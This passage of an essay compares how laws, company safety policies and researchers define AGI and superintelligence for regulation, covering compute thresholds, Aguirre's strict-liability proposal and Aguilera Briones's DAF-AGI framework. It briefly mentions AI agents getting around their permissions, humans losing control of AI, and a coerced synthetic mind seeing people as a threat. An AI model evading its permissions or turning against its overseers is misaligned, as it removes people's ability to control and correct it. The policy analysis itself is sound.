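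Company safety policies come closest to Toner's idea of naming the milestone that matters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. The threshold for AI research is partly economic. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets the "High" level at AI that would help as much as giving each of the company's researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This describes capability in a single occupation, which OpenAI singled out because automating it could speed up everything else.

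| Rule | What triggers it | What the trigger measures |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Competence at a wide range of tasks | Generality |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | A presumption above 10²⁵ training calculations | Computing power, as a sign of capability |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Uses such as hiring | Deployment |
| California's frontier AI law | Over 10²⁶ training calculations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Computing power and company size |
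| Company safety policies | Help with weapons, cyberattacks or AI research | Specific capabilities |

Computing power is a crude guide to danger. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year. A model that took 4 × 10²⁶ calculations to build in 2026 would then take 10²⁶ in 2028, so a developer could build an equally capable one without triggering California's rules. A specialised biology model could also be dangerous at a small fraction of either threshold.

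Lawmakers can accept a crude trigger because it is meant to set off protective action early, and that purpose can tolerate false alarms. Aguilera Briones distinguishes definitions of this kind from those that have to settle whether AGI has arrived. If a harmless model crosses the European threshold, its developer does some unnecessary paperwork. But if an expert panel had wrongly verified AGI, Microsoft would have lost billions of dollars, and if the panel had wrongly refused to verify it, OpenAI would have lost billions.

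Specific thresholds can also lead to decisions when the label "AGI" doesn't. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks, the highest rating in its framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyberattack abilities. Two days later, OpenAI announced the AGI era, but the announcement didn't change what anyone was allowed to do.

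"AGI" and "superintelligence" appear in official documents, usually as the name of a subject. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, whose work includes the technologies that might lead to AGI. No right or duty depends on the committee finding that AGI exists. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). A company can hire an auditor without knowing whether any of its systems is superintelligent. A vague word does little harm in either document, and the public can learn from it roughly what the officials are worried about.

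### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, wants the law to do much more. He would keep the abbreviation AGI but have it stand for high *autonomy*, *generality* and *intelligence*. The executive summary of *Keep the Future Human* argues that this combination makes people effective and would also let machines replace them altogether. He links this combination to mass unemployment, a few companies gaining enormous power, and humans losing control of AI.

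Aguirre's main legal tool is *strict liability*. If an AI agent empties a customer's bank account, the customer would normally have to show that the developer had been careless. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Aguirre would treat creating or operating AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous as an "abnormally dangerous" activity (Keep the Future Human), a category American courts already apply to explosives. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any of the companies responsible, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves.

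A system that lacks one of the three properties would face lighter rules.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | High | Low | High, at driving | Existing vehicle rules, with no extra liability |
| Powerful model that only answers questions | Low | High | High | Ordinary liability |
| Trustworthy but limited personal assistant | High | High | Low | Reduced liability |
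| Full A-G-I | High | High | High | Strict liability and the heaviest regulation |

This is a clever use of separate categories, because developers can choose how much autonomy to give a system. A company that wanted to avoid strict liability could have its model ask for approval before acting and still sell a very useful product. Under a single AGI threshold, companies would have no such choice. Courts can also investigate autonomy fairly easily, since records can show which actions a person approved.

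But each property needs its own threshold, so people may argue over three thresholds instead of one. If a system's abilities were uneven, its developer's lawyers would surely point to the weakest ones. Aguirre's standard for "full" AGI would help them because it requires a system to match or exceed top experts on essentially all cognitive tasks, which he acknowledges no human does. He does name two lower grades, *human-competitive* and *expert-competitive* general-purpose AI, and would license systems in tiers before they reached full AGI.

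A model's autonomy isn't always fixed, because anyone can turn a question-answering model into an agent by connecting it to the right tools. Joint liability partly deals with this, because the company that made the model and the company that added the tools could both be responsible. But it might be unfair to a model developer who had tried hard to prevent that use.

The biggest gap is in covering dangers that don't require all three properties. A model that explains how to make a virus can do terrible harm without acting on its own. Aguirre recognizes this and suggests placing an expert virology system in a stricter regulatory tier even if it is narrow and passive. This is sensible, but it means the combination can't be the only trigger for regulation.

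Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use similar properties but treat them separately, because each raises different questions for regulators. An agent's autonomy helps determine where people need to supervise it. An agent that follows a fixed sequence of steps may need little checking, while one that chooses its own may need extensive safety tests. Regulators who ignore the difference will either hold back the simple agent or fail to catch the dangerous one. Their list also includes *efficacy*, a system's power to affect its surroundings, which Aguirre's three letters leave out. Efficacy matters because the same model is more dangerous when it controls a power station than when it controls a calendar.

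Aguirre doesn't trust definitions to stop superintelligence, so he proposes a hard limit on computing power, starting at 10²⁷ calculations for a model, a hundred times the European threshold, and a limit on how fast a model can run. He accepts that better methods would make these limits less effective over time. He wants companies not to build full AGI until they can control it, so a rule that covered a few harmless systems would probably trouble him less than a rule that missed a dangerous one. Someone who thinks AGI would do more good than harm would set different limits.

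### Which category for which policy?

Kanan would govern his two paths separately. For economic automation, he worries about misuse, over-reliance and centralisation. He thinks these systems could start a renaissance if everyone can use them, but will entrench inequality if a few companies control access. He expects the effects to reach universities first, since AI can already do much of an average student's coursework.

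Synthetic minds would also raise the question of how to treat them. An employer could let such a mind follow its own goals, which might not be the company's, or force it to work. Kanan thinks forcing it would be wrong, and also dangerous because an enslaved agent might come to see people as a threat. He compares economic automation to a spreadsheet and a synthetic mind to an employee. Both are useful to a business, but it has obligations only to the employee.

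A labour ministry shouldn't have to wait for philosophers to settle whether machines can suffer. A system might put thousands of clerks out of work whether or not it has an inner life, and the clerks need the same help either way.

But a regulator would have to decide whether each system was on the path to economic automation or to a synthetic mind, and a company that wants obedient digital workers has a strong incentive to describe its product as an ordinary tool. Control is also a problem on both paths, since an agent can get around its permissions without having a mind of its own. Rules on control that applied only to synthetic minds would cover none of the systems now in use.

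Two regimes also can't cover all the main policy questions, because each question depends on different facts.

| Policy question | What to measure | What would be misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Which workers will need retraining or income support? | Economic capability in each occupation, including price and supervision, then the effect on jobs and wages | A total score for mental abilities |
| Do people owe the system moral consideration? | Whether it can suffer or flourish, and whether it has goals of its own | How many jobs it can do |
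| Could the system contribute to a catastrophe? | Specific dangerous abilities, autonomy, and what it can reach | Whether it counts as AGI |
| Will a few people gain too much power? | Who owns the systems, who can use them and on what terms | Any measure of capability |

Concentration of power fits least well into any scheme for classifying AI. Two identical models would get the same score on every test, but if anyone could download one for free and only its owner's friends could use the other, they would have very different effects on who holds power. A regulator would learn more about those effects from contracts and market shares than from test scores. Under OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, for example, the number of cloud companies allowed to sell OpenAI's models changed in April 2026 without any change to the models.

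Measuring human-like cognition doesn't directly answer any of the four questions, and none of the laws above uses it as a trigger. It may still be useful as an early warning. If poor memory keeps AI out of jobs that last for months, a labour ministry should take note when memory scores rise, and then check whether the systems can do those jobs.

### Who writes the definition?

Even a good category can fail if the wrong people control it. For this reason, DAF-AGI, Aguilera Briones's June 2026 framework for judging definitions of AGI, has two parts.

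In the first part, a definition gets a rating of low, partial or high on five criteria:

- whether competent people could agree on the result of a test;
- whether the definition requires breadth that nobody can adjust after seeing the results;
- whether it states how much autonomy a system needs;
- whether it specifies the people or other standard for comparison;
- whether its meaning stays stable over time.

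There is no total score, because a total would hide the disagreements that the framework is supposed to reveal.

The second part is an audit without ratings. It records who wrote the definition, who benefits from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal that decision, and who may change the definition. A definition isn't wrong just because its author has an interest in the verdict. A safety standard that a company wrote for itself might be excellent, but the public would have good reason to want a second opinion.

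The audit shows that the expert panel ended OpenAI's sole power to declare AGI under the clause. Under the 2019 deal, OpenAI had written the definition, its board would certify that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI would gain if it did. From October 2025 the panel would have had to confirm that decision, but the definition was still OpenAI's and the two companies could rewrite the agreement by mutual consent, as they did six months later. Company safety policies look worse, because OpenAI wrote the cyber threshold that Astra crossed, decided that Astra had crossed it, and can change it. OpenAI decided against its own commercial interest in that case, but outsiders can't count on it doing so every time.

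Aguilera Briones also argues that countries need *definitional sovereignty*, the ability to contest, certify and revise the definitions their rules depend on. A country can build its own data centres and still regulate "high-risk AI" according to a definition from abroad. He accepts borrowing a foreign standard if the country can check it, help to revise it and abandon it when necessary. Giving a domestic ministry or a favoured national company control of the definitions wouldn't be enough, because it could bend them to suit itself just as a foreign company could.

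To demonstrate the ratings, he applied them to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on performance at tasks the claimant can choose. It failed under DeepMind's levels, the cognitive profile and Chollet's learning efficiency. It could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

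These results shouldn't carry much weight yet. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, sorted them into families, did all the scoring and ran the demonstration himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. He says that this doesn't validate the framework, and that other people would need to apply it independently and compare their ratings. They might well disagree about whether a definition deserves "partial" or "low". The audit needs less expertise, at least where the documents are public. For example, anyone can read OpenAI's old description of its structure to find out who would have decided that AGI had arrived.
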